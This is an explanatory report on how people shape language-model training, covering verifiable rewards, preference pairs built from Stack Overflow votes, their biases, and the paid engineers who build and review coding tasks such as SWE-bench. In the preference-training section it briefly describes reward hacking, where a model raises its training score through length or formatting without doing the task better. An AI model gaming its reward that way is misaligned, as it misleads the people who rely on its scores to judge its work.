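# Human feedback and expert review in language-model training: code compared with economics and other contested fields

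## What makes an answer checkable, and where do people enter training?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model learns to make these predictions through training, a procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that its output moves closer to some target. People supply the targets, directly or indirectly. They write the text that the model imitates, rate and correct its answers, and write the programs that mark answers right or wrong.

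In programming, a computer can test much of the human judgement used in training. If a user asks for a function (a small reusable piece of code) that sorts a list of numbers, anyone who doubts the answer can run it. If the user asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, there is nothing to run. That question is contested, meaning that qualified experts disagree on it after seeing the same evidence. Both requests go through the same stages of training, but what people contribute differs at nearly every stage.

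### One model, from raw text to finished assistant

Commercial laboratories publish little about their training data, so the clearest view comes from a model whose makers released all of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and documents their data, code and intermediate versions. Other developers may train their models differently. This section follows the larger "Think" model, which has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

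Initial training, or pretraining, used about 5.5 trillion tokens, largely text from crawled sources, including academic papers. At each step, the model was trained to predict the token the original author had written next. A collection that large will contain many sorting functions, some of them broken, and many arguments about the minimum wage, and nobody grades either kind. The model is trained on wrong functions as well as right ones, although the developers repeated higher-quality documents more often. Pretraining and two shorter rounds on selected data and long documents took about 47 of the project's 56 days.

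Everything after that is post-training, which shapes how the model answers. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model went on predicting tokens, but now in about 2.25 million examples of a request followed by a good answer. Ettinger and colleagues gathered requests from earlier open collections and had other models write the answers, rather than paying people to write them. For one large set of Python problems, they drew up to 16 answers per problem from QwQ-32B, an open model, and kept those that passed test cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Answers to ordinary chat requests, such as a question about the minimum wage, came from another model, DeepSeek R1, and had no such tests to pass. The filters that did apply removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, so somebody had to decide what counted as such a value.

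The third stage trains on preferences. In its classic form, a rater (a person who scores or compares model answers) sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Raters cannot keep up with the millions of answers that a model produces during training, so developers fit a second model to the raters' choices. This reward model predicts how good an answer is, and developers train the main model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a technical overview, that this approach is attractive because someone can compare two answers in any subject. He adds that a reward model can give high scores for length or formatting, which can lead to reward hacking, where the main model raises its training score without doing the intended task better.

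Olmo's developers used no raters or reward model for the Think version. They built 200,000 preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a model in the same family about fifty times smaller. They did this because further fine-tuning on the strong model's answers had made Olmo worse, while training on the contrast between strong and weak answers made it better. If the prompt asks for a sorting function, the preference label is probably right, because the small model makes more mistakes. On a question about the minimum wage, the label only shows which model was bigger, since nobody has judged which answer is better economics.

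Human raters still help train language models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) states that workers from data platforms help to improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data and feedback that users send by pressing a thumbs button, alongside web text, code, privately obtained datasets and machine-written text. Both documents are the company's own statements and give little detail. The summary, for instance, gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion" tokens, with no breakdown.

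In the last stage of the Olmo recipe, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, each answer gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Where a fixed check computes the score, it is a verifiable reward. For mathematics, Olmo's check compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs test cases, and the developers tried two scores: the share of tests passed, and 1 for passing all of them with 0 otherwise. The score then becomes an "advantage", which is the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group:

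A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight sorting functions and six pass every test. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.75, so each working function has an advantage of +0.25 and each broken one −0.75. Training then makes the model more likely to write the working functions and less likely to write the broken ones. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the developers drop it. A check is therefore useful in training only while different attempts get different scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this kind of reward shows whether an attempt succeeded, but not where it went wrong.

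The roughly 100,000 requests in this stage covered mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat. The minimum-wage question would fall under general chat, where no program can compute the score. For these requests, the developers used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Wolfe lists known weaknesses of such judges, including a bias toward long answers and their own answers, and difficulty scoring answers to questions they could not have answered themselves.

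Ettinger and colleagues also continued the reinforcement learning after the first release, from 750 steps to 2,300, and not every score improved. The model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a benchmark for following precise instructions, and from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. Its score fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, where a model judge picks winners in open-ended chat, even though the training mix included chat requests. That drop is several times the usual variation between runs, which is about 1.2 points. But one long run of one model is too little evidence to conclude that training on checkable tasks generally harms performance on other tasks.

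The order of the stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a more recent open recipe from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a flagship model that began post-training with reinforcement learning, as five separate specialists in areas such as search and scientific reasoning. The team then merged the specialists into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. About 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that models or other programs generated them. So even pretraining, the stage that seems most plainly to consist of human writing, now includes a good deal of text that people influenced only by designing the process that made it.

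### Writing the check and being the check

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) says of post-training that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgement using a program. People contribute to both the judge and the program, but in different ways.

A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as specified. For example, it might check that a function given the list 3, 1, 2 returns 1, 2, 3. Once a programmer has written the test, it applies the same criterion to every function, even the ten-thousandth, without further human judgment, and a sceptic can rerun it. When a rater prefers one answer on the minimum wage to another, the only check is the rater's opinion. A second rater may choose differently, and so may the first rater a week later.

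People can make mistakes in both jobs, so training projects also employ validators, who check whether a task, an answer, a test or another person's rating is sound before anyone uses it. This checking is also easier for the sorting function. A validator who suspects that a unit test is faulty can run it on a function known to work, but one who doubts a rating of the minimum-wage answer has to read the answer and form another opinion.

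Opinion is still a good check for some purposes. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes properties whose truth lies in human judgement from properties whose truth lies in the world. Whether a joke is funny is a matter of human judgement, so asking people is a cheap and appropriate way to check. An answer on the minimum wage has properties of both sorts. A rater can tell by reading whether the explanation is clear, but whether employment would fall depends on what employers do. A rater who clicks on "the better answer" gives one verdict on both, and the preference pair does not record how much of that verdict was about clarity.

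### What makes a check easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is the best-known account of why some tasks are easier to train on than others. Wei observes that a solution is often much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. His "law" holds that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Cunningham sorts tasks by the cost of checking, which Wei does not list separately, although checking many answers at once is feasible only when each check is cheap.

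| Condition | A function that sorts a list | Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Yes: the same items, in order | No: experts disagree, and the question leaves open how large a rise, where and for whom |
| Speed | A fraction of a second | Years, for anyone who waits to see what happens |
| Low cost | Almost nothing per answer, with thousands checked at once | Data collection, or an expert's time for every answer |
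| Low noise | The same verdict on every run, though the tests can miss faults | The verdict varies with the expert and the method |
| Graded scores | The share of tests passed | Experts can rank answers, but their rankings differ |

In an example from Wei that resembles the minimum wage question, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for a population. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* adds that the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place. This condition separates the two requests even more sharply, because a programmer can run a sorting function a thousand times on the same list, while no government can take a city back to the day before the wage rise and try again without it.

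The law is a practitioner's generalisation, and "proportional" is not defined in measurable units. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the argument because progress on tasks that are hard to check would then mostly go uncounted. Karpathy allows that a skill without a check may still improve through imitation, or because practice on checkable tasks happens to carry over, though he would not rely on it.

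Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, such as by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or good test cases for code. A program can then quickly and consistently apply a standard that people already share, but it can't supply the standard. Somebody could easily write an answer key saying that the minimum wage reduces employment, and a program could cheaply compare a million answers with it in an afternoon. Experts would still disagree about whether the key was right, and the model would learn the opinion of whoever wrote it.

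The sorting function is also harder to check than the table suggests. A function that discards duplicates before sorting returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2, so it passes the test above. But given 2, 2, 1 it returns 1, 2 and loses a number. Cunningham lists "whether code passes a specific test" among the things that are easy to verify, and "whether code fulfills a specification" among those that are hard to verify, along with whether an academic paper is any good. A second test with a repeated number would expose the fault in this sorting function, but in larger software the gap between passing a test and fulfilling the specification can be large. Wei thinks any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but can't tell from the screen whether the site keeps private messages private, which is also part of the specification.

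Checkability should therefore be judged question by question rather than field by field. Programmers argue about whether a name is clear or a design will be easy to change in two years. Unit tests cannot settle such questions, which need raters just as essays do. Economics, meanwhile, involves a lot of arithmetic. If the minimum wage rises by 10 per cent and employment among the affected workers falls by 2 per cent, the ratio of the two changes is −0.2, and the check that Olmo's developers used for mathematics could mark that answer without an economist. For answers that no key can mark, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing reliance on rubrics, checklists of what a good answer must contain, which break one large judgement into smaller ones. A rubric could include a check that the answer computes the −0.2 correctly, but whether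 the wage rise caused the fall in employment would remain contested.

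## How do votes on Stack Overflow become a training signal?

Stack Overflow, a website that opened in 2008, lets programmers post questions and answer each other's. Its users had been grading these answers in public, for free, for years before laboratories paid people to compare model answers. It was the first site in the Stack Exchange network, which now also covers subjects such as mathematics, philosophy and economics. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) report in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* that Stack Overflow alone has over 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

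Readers can vote an answer up or down, and the site shows upvotes minus downvotes beside it. Answers with more net votes appear higher on the page. The site does not ask voters whether they have run the code. The person who asked the question can also accept one answer. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) takes acceptance as a sign that the asker found the answer helpful.

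Developers of early text collections used the votes to choose and arrange text. The Pile, an open collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, included at most three answers per question, each with at least three upvotes. The developers of Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, sorted the answers to each question from most votes to fewest. Both collections were used for ordinary next-token prediction, so the votes affected only which answers were included or the order in which they appeared.

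### From votes to preference pairs

Votes also show which of two answers readers liked better, which is all that a preference pair needs. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score by this rule:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count gets a score of −1. Otherwise, the score is logarithmic and rises by about one each time the votes double, so going from 10 votes to 20 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

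Suppose two people have answered a question about sorting a list. The first answer has 312 upvotes, and the asker accepted it. The base-2 logarithm of 313 is 8.29, which rounds to 8, and acceptance adds 1, for a score of 9. The second answer has 40 upvotes and was not accepted. The logarithm of 41 is 5.36, so it scores 5. The two answers become a preference pair, and training adjusts a reward model to score the first above the second. The pair records only which answer is preferred, so scores of 9 and 5 give the same training signal as scores of 9 and 8.

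Rounding gives every unaccepted answer with 22 to 44 upvotes a score of 5, and two answers with the same score never form a pair. But if the asker accepts an answer with 22 upvotes, it scores 6 and ranks above an unaccepted answer with 44, so the asker's opinion outweighs 22 additional upvotes. Unaccepted answers with zero, one and two upvotes score 0, 1 and 2, so on a question that few people read, a single vote can decide which answer the reward model learns to prefer.

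Askell and colleagues built 5.8 million training pairs this way. They could use only questions with at least two answers that had different scores, which rules out many. In the data that Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues collected across the network, about 10 per cent of questions had no answer and 42 per cent had only one.

Askell and colleagues used the pairs as a warm-up for reward models, before training them on much smaller sets of comparisons made for a particular purpose, such as choosing the better summary of an article. About 70 per cent of the warm-up data came from Stack Exchange, and the rest came from Reddit and Wikipedia edits. In models with more than about a billion weights, the warm-up clearly raised accuracy when there were only 500 purpose-made pairs, and it still helped, though less, when there were 5,000.

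Two of the researchers' findings suggest that the exact ranking of the answers mattered less than one might expect. The warm-up worked better when they labelled the answers in each pair separately, one as "good" and the other as "bad", than when they kept the ranking. The advantage was 5 percentage points with 500 purpose-made pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect a model that has learned one forum's ranking has to unlearn it before it can learn another. Preference training also carried over poorly to new tasks unless the model practised predicting the text of the better answer too. They guess that preferences alone teach a model shallow cues such as length.

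To study whether code was correct, the same researchers used tests instead of votes. They took about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had models write new versions, and paired versions that passed the tests with versions that failed.

In April 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published *StackLlama*, a guide to training one of Meta's LLaMA models with human feedback. The guide says it used Stack Exchange because gathering human feedback is complex and expensive, and the forum's users had already provided some. Both projects are old, and neither shows what laboratories do today.

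### Do votes find correct code?

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether votes help programmers tell secure code from insecure code. They searched Stack Overflow for Java code that uses security functions and kept the pieces that appeared at least twice in similar form. They labelled each piece by hand against a list of known mistakes, such as writing a fixed encryption key into the program. The 644 insecure answers averaged 14 net votes, and the 785 secure ones averaged 5.

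Fischer and colleagues compared the votes for the two groups using a test based on ranks, which a few hugely popular answers cannot distort, and found no significant difference (p = 0.97). This suggests that readers could learn almost nothing about an answer's security from its votes, and the averages are not good evidence that programmers prefer insecure code. Acceptance was no more useful. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 (45 per cent) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The sample covers one language and favours code that people copied and viewed often, so the 45 per cent does not apply to Stack Overflow as a whole.

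Encrypted connections were the worst area, with 355 insecure answers out of 505. When a program connects to a server, it should check the server's certificate and stop with an error if the certificate is invalid. One popular fix makes the program trust every certificate. The error disappears and the asker's problem seems solved, but the program will now also connect to an impostor. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers dealt with these connections, and askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers in it. Only one answer warned against using the code in a real product, and 25 had no warning in either the answer or the comments.

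Running the code would not have helped those voters, because the insecure program does exactly what they wanted. In more ordinary cases, running it helps a lot. Someone who only reads the sorting function that discards duplicates may think it looks fine, but someone who runs it on their own list and gets back fewer numbers than they put in will know it is wrong. The second person's vote is based on a small test, often on data nobody else has tried. The site adds it to votes based only on how the code looks, and nobody who downloads the totals can separate the two kinds.

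Some faults are also unlikely to appear the first time code is run. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) looked for misuse of programming interfaces, the ready-made functions through which a program uses a library or another system. Their tool worked out the usual ways of calling these functions from more than 380,000 Java projects, then flagged Stack Overflow posts that departed from them, for example by leaving out a check or making calls in the wrong order. It flagged about 31 per cent of 217,818 posts, though some of that code may be unusual but sound, because the tool treats common practice as correct. Misuse of this kind can make a program crash or hold on to memory and files it no longer needs, which may cause no trouble for hours. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest.

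Correct answers can also become wrong when the software changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, collected 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". About three-quarters of a sample they checked by hand were obsolete. Askers had accepted 44.1 per cent of the answers in the collection, and the researchers found no case in which an asker moved the acceptance mark to a newer or corrected answer. Of 669 hand-checked obsolete answers, only 20.5 per cent were ever updated. Because the researchers chose answers that already had complaints, these figures do not show how common obsolete answers are.

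Most of the obsolete answers were probably out of date when they were posted, since commenters pointed out 58.4 per cent of them within a day. But age does matter for the votes, because an answer rarely loses the ones it has. An answer from 2010 might have collected 300 upvotes before a new version of the language broke it, while a working answer from 2020 has 20. Under the rule of Askell and colleagues they score 8 and 4, so the reward model learns to prefer the broken answer.

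### Votes that follow other votes

An answer's position on the page also affects its votes. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal votes oldest first, and after that it ordered them randomly. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used the change as a natural experiment on Stack Overflow. They found that an older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to get the vote when it came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page, presumably because people read less carefully when there is more to read.

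The researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which paid workers chose the best answers to questions about English, with either two or eight answers per question. For some workers, they displayed random vote counts beside the answers and sorted the answers by those counts. With eight answers, these workers chose from the top half 68 per cent of the time. This closely matched real voting on the network's non-technical sites, where the top answers are presumably ranked higher because they are better. After the researchers controlled for position, the random counts had no clear effect of their own, but the effects of position and vote count were hard to separate because the counts determined the order.

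The text of the answers still mattered. When Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman averaged over position, workers tended to favour the same answers whether they had two or eight to choose from. So votes contain some information about quality, but developers who use the raw totals also pick up the effects of page layout.

Acceptance can also attract votes. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, even though the text was the same. Askell and colleagues' rule therefore counts acceptance twice, once as the extra point and again through the votes it attracts.

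Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, estimated several of these effects with instrumental variables, a method common in economics. It relies on finding something that changes an answer's position, for example, but does not affect its votes in any other way. The estimated effect of position was up to 1.9 times as large as under ordinary regression, and the effect of the answerer's gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large. Ordinary regression had overstated the effect of early votes about twofold. These estimates depend on there being no other route to the votes, which the researchers have to argue for because the data cannot prove it.

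If researchers know how position affects votes, they can try to correct for it. Liu and colleagues model the chance that a vote is positive as

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here q is the quality of the answer, R the share of its votes so far that are positive, L its relative length and D its rank on the page. The other three symbols are weights that the researchers fit to the voting history. In first place the position term is β/2, in second place β/3, and in tenth place β/11. If two answers have three upvotes each, but one collected them at the top of the page and the other in second place, the model gives the second a higher quality, since its votes were harder to get.

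Liu and colleagues report that their corrected rankings agreed better with GPT-4o's judgements of answer quality than the site's own ranking did. They used a language model as the judge because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. A model judge has biases, so this evidence is encouraging but weak. For code, researchers could have run the answers instead.

### What fifteen million pairs taught a reward model

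Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, found in *WorldPM* that votes can be useful for training in very large numbers. They first compared three forums, using 800,000 pairs of responses from each. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, the model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

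In the tests that Wang and colleagues call objective, each item pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, in subjects such as coding, mathematics and science, where a test or an answer key can show which is correct. The largest model improved steadily on all of these tests as it trained on more forum pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions, and the smallest did not improve on any. Models of every size got better at rejecting both answers with a planted factual error and well-written answers that missed the question.

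On the subjective tests, by contrast, more forum data did not help at any model size, and in some cases performance got worse. The right choice in these tests was the one preferred by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, by trained annotators, or by GPT-4.

Style is the researchers' leading explanation for the lack of improvement on subjective labels. Early in training, the model agreed with the voters on 82 per cent of pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent where they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, agreement rose on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and held steady on the others, so the model relied less on length. Some of the people and models who supplied the subjective labels apparently still favoured longer answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter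 model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels. But extra forum data still brought no gain, and the adjustment hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, so style is probably not the whole explanation.

They also trained on the forum data first, as Askell and colleagues had, and then on purpose-made comparisons. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the 72-billion-parameter model then picked the right answer, adjusted for style. Guessing would give 50%.

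| Test | 7,000 new pairs, no forum data | 7,000 new pairs, after forum data | 800,000 new pairs, no forum data | 800,000 new pairs, after forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | 70.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 70.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.7 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| Human preferences in open chat | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

When there was little purpose-made data, adding the votes raised scores by about eight points on Python problems and about two on chat preferences. Most of that benefit disappeared once there were 800,000 new comparison pairs. A laboratory that can afford to collect that many comparisons may have little need for Stack Overflow votes.

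Votes that miss security holes can still teach a model to recognise correct code, probably because they contain two kinds of error. Some votes are wrong for haphazard reasons, such as which answer happened to be on top that day, and these errors partly cancel out over millions of pairs. Errors that most voters share do not cancel out, so if nearly everybody upvotes the fix that trusts every certificate, training on another million votes will only reinforce the mistake. The Python test would not reveal it either, since it checks only whether programs give the right output.

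### What a vote can mean in economics

Economics Stack Exchange uses the same software and voting buttons as Stack Overflow, but it has roughly ten thousand questions, while Stack Overflow has more than a thousand times as many. A smaller site has fewer voters, and the scoring rule is least reliable when there are few votes.

Even with more voters, votes on economics answers would mean something different from votes on code. When an asker accepts an answer on Stack Overflow, they can usually run their broken program and see whether the answer fixes it. Someone who asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment has no comparable test. They can accept the answer they find clearest or most convincing, but they are poorly placed to judge it because they asked about something they didn't know. Other voters may be experts who can check the algebra and references, which is useful. But if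 most of them learned from the same textbooks, a high score may mostly reflect what those textbooks teach.

No known study of votes on the economics site is comparable to the one on Java security, and such a study seems hard to run for contested questions. Fischer and colleagues could label code as insecure because security researchers agree on what the mistakes are. A researcher would have to settle the argument among economists before labeling an answer on the minimum wage as wrong.

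The nearest evidence comes from other subjects. Liu and colleagues compared voting habits across the network's 120 largest communities. In mathematical communities, voters tended to agree with the existing majority but paid relatively little attention to what was popular at the time. In politics and philosophy, as in the religious communities, voters followed the majority less but were more sensitive to popular discussions. The researchers attributed the difference to mathematics being provable and to the role of personal and social beliefs in the other subjects, but they did not test this explanation. It still shows why agreement among voters is hard to interpret. Two mathematicians may vote the same way because the second copied the first, or because both checked the proof. In economics, voters can check a derivation much as mathematicians do, but on the effects of a policy they may behave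 more like voters on the politics site.

The network's rules also keep out many contested questions. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues note that the sites remove posts that are too subjective, argumentative, or likely to start a discussion instead of getting an answer. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" would probably be removed, while a question about how economists measure its effects might stay. Preference pairs from Stack Exchange therefore include few of the questions on which experts disagree.

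A reward model trained on these pairs will still score any answer about the minimum wage. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on the network's mathematics site scored 83.3 on RewardBench, almost as high as one trained on all the sites. They take this as evidence that general preferences carry over from one subject to another, which may be true of clarity and relevance. But if preferences carry over, programmers and mathematicians could largely determine how a reward model scores economics answers. They may like short, confident replies with one solution, which suit a question about sorting a list. On the minimum wage, that preference could lead to higher scores for answers that leave out the disagreement.

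### Fewer questions, and data for sale

The supply of new votes is shrinking. Stack Overflow received roughly 200,000 new questions a month at its height in the mid-2010s, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. The decline began before chat assistants existed and sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Older questions keep their votes, but there will be far fewer votes on questions and answers about newer programming tools. Many programmers now take their problems to coding assistants, where the company running the assistant, but not the public, can see what they accept or reject.

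Contributors to Stack Overflow publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse their posts if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Most of the studies above used free copies of the site's data. The company also sells access, and announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI in May 2024. Neither announcement included a price or an explanation of how votes would be used in training.

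Outsiders do not know how much current laboratories rely on these votes. In the clearest statement, Wang and colleagues report that adding their forum-trained model to the Qwen team's internal training process brought gains of 4 to 8 per cent on the company's own evaluations, but they do not name a released model that benefited. Olmo 3's developers did not use votes to build their preference pairs, and Anthropic's brief summary for Claude Opus 5 does not show whether the model's preference data include votes. Votes can also reach a model even if no one makes pairs from them, because an ordinary copy of a Stack Overflow page lists the answers in order of votes, with the count beside each one.

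## What are engineers paid to do when models are trained to code?

Readers who voted on Stack Overflow picked the questions themselves and did not have to run the code before voting. A laboratory that pays engineers can choose the problems, require them to run the code, and pay someone else to check the result.

Laboratories seldom describe this work, so most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, interviews and job adverts. The exception is the review of coding benchmarks, the public sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. OpenAI has published how engineers reviewed two of these benchmarks and how many faults they found. Training sets contain similar tasks, but their owners rarely disclose who reviewed them or what the reviewers rejected.

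### From written explanations to scored tasks

According to unnamed sources in Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023), OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 40 per cent were programmers creating data on software engineering, and the rest labelled images, audio and other material. OpenAI declined to comment.

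A developer in South America described the five-hour unpaid test he took for the job. For each problem, he had to explain his approach in written English and then write a solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe what was wrong and how to correct it, not just fix it. Public code usually contains the finished program without this reasoning. For the sorting function, a contractor might write that the list can contain repeated numbers, so the function must not discard duplicates, and then give the code. Fine-tuning on such examples trains a model to predict both the explanation and the program.

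Engineers also judge the code that models produce. Efrati, a reporter at The Information, wrote that for more than a year OpenAI had used programmers from Turing, which supplies part-time software engineers, to vet and improve its models' coding. When Google managers learned of this, they asked Turing whether the same job would take 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers. Programmers who compare two model answers do the same job as other raters, but they can run both programs before choosing.

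Much of the demand is now for tasks that a computer can score. Each task needs an instruction, a grader (the program that scores each attempt) and an environment, which for coding is usually a copy of a software project with the tools to edit and run it. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that software engineers build the environments, while contractors who know the subject design tasks, write expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts.

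Barber and Denain, in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, drew on interviews and messages from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that sell environments. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much as those who share. Mechanize, a company that makes software engineering tasks, estimates that about $2,400 of computing goes into each task during training. If that is right, a faulty task can waste more in computing than it cost to make.

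Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That sum would have covered environments for other office work as well as code.

The work seems to require more experience than it did in 2023, when Semafor described the contractors as typically having no computer science degree or advanced coding knowledge. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, offered professionals in the United States $90,000 to $200,000 a year in an advert on the Python language's website. Applicants had to discuss their experience of software engineering and annotation, which means labelling or judging data. Another Mercor advert, *Exceptional Software Engineers (Coding Agent Experience)*, sought people who had worked with coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands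 by themselves. *RepoGenesis* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose developers paid two people with PhDs about $100 an hour to check the quality of its tests.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them. One problem is making sure contractors do the work themselves instead of handing it to a language model. Another is telling a hard task from an impossible one, since a model fails nearly every attempt at either. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, a company can pay another engineer to try the task in a "blind solve", which shows that the task is possible if the engineer succeeds.

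### How an issue becomes a score

Programmers had already done much of the work of making these tasks before laboratories wanted them. GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, keeps each project's code and a record of every change in a repository. Someone who finds a fault can describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer who fixes it submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before adding it to the code. Pull requests often include new unit tests.

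SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, turned resolved issues from 12 Python repositories into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the scoring works. The whole process goes roughly like this:

1. Find a resolved issue and the pull request that fixed it.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the fix.
3. Separate the programmer's fix from the tests in the pull request, and hide both from the model.
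4. Run the tests on the old code, then add the programmer's fix and run them again. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are "fail-to-pass" tests, which check whether the fault has gone. Tests that pass both times are "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that the rest of the software still works.
5. Give the model the issue text and the old code, and let it edit the files.
6. Run both sets of tests on the edited code. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

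For the sorting function, the issue might be that the list 2, 2, 1 comes back as 1, 2. The fail-to-pass test would check for 1, 2, 2. The pass-to-pass tests would check that 3, 1, 2 still comes back as 1, 2, 3.

Developers can automate most of this. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories and ended with 21,336 tasks, or just under 5 per cent. Its developers kept only pull requests that met conditions such as including tests and describing the problem well enough. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each task, and a program ran the tests before and after the fix. Another project, SWE-smith, starts with working code, adds bugs automatically, and keeps those that make at least one existing test fail.

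The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many custom-made tasks would cost about $5 million to $49 million. Kourabi and Patel infer that leading laboratories probably combine mined and artificial bugs.

Running the tests before and after the original programmer's fix shows that this fix passes, but engineers have to check whether the tests would reject a different, equally correct fix.

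OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported in an issue that one function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A model might reasonably respond by making the setting work. The maintainers instead decided to phase it out, and the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in 0.24. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the maintainers settled on its wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see, so the model would have to guess the wording.

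The test was good enough for the maintainers, who wanted to know whether their own change worked. It became unfair when someone reused it to grade programmers who had not taken part in the discussion.

### Three reviewers and the harshest label

To find tasks like this one, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers judged the tasks instead of the models' answers. OpenAI's engineers had first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test and train applicants. The developers were not necessarily experts in the 12 repositories, but they had time to get to know the code.

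Three developers separately reviewed each task. They rated, from 0 to 3, how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Ratings of 2 and 3 were severe. OpenAI kept the highest of the three developers' ratings, so one severe rating was enough to remove a task. Reviewers could also flag other major problems.

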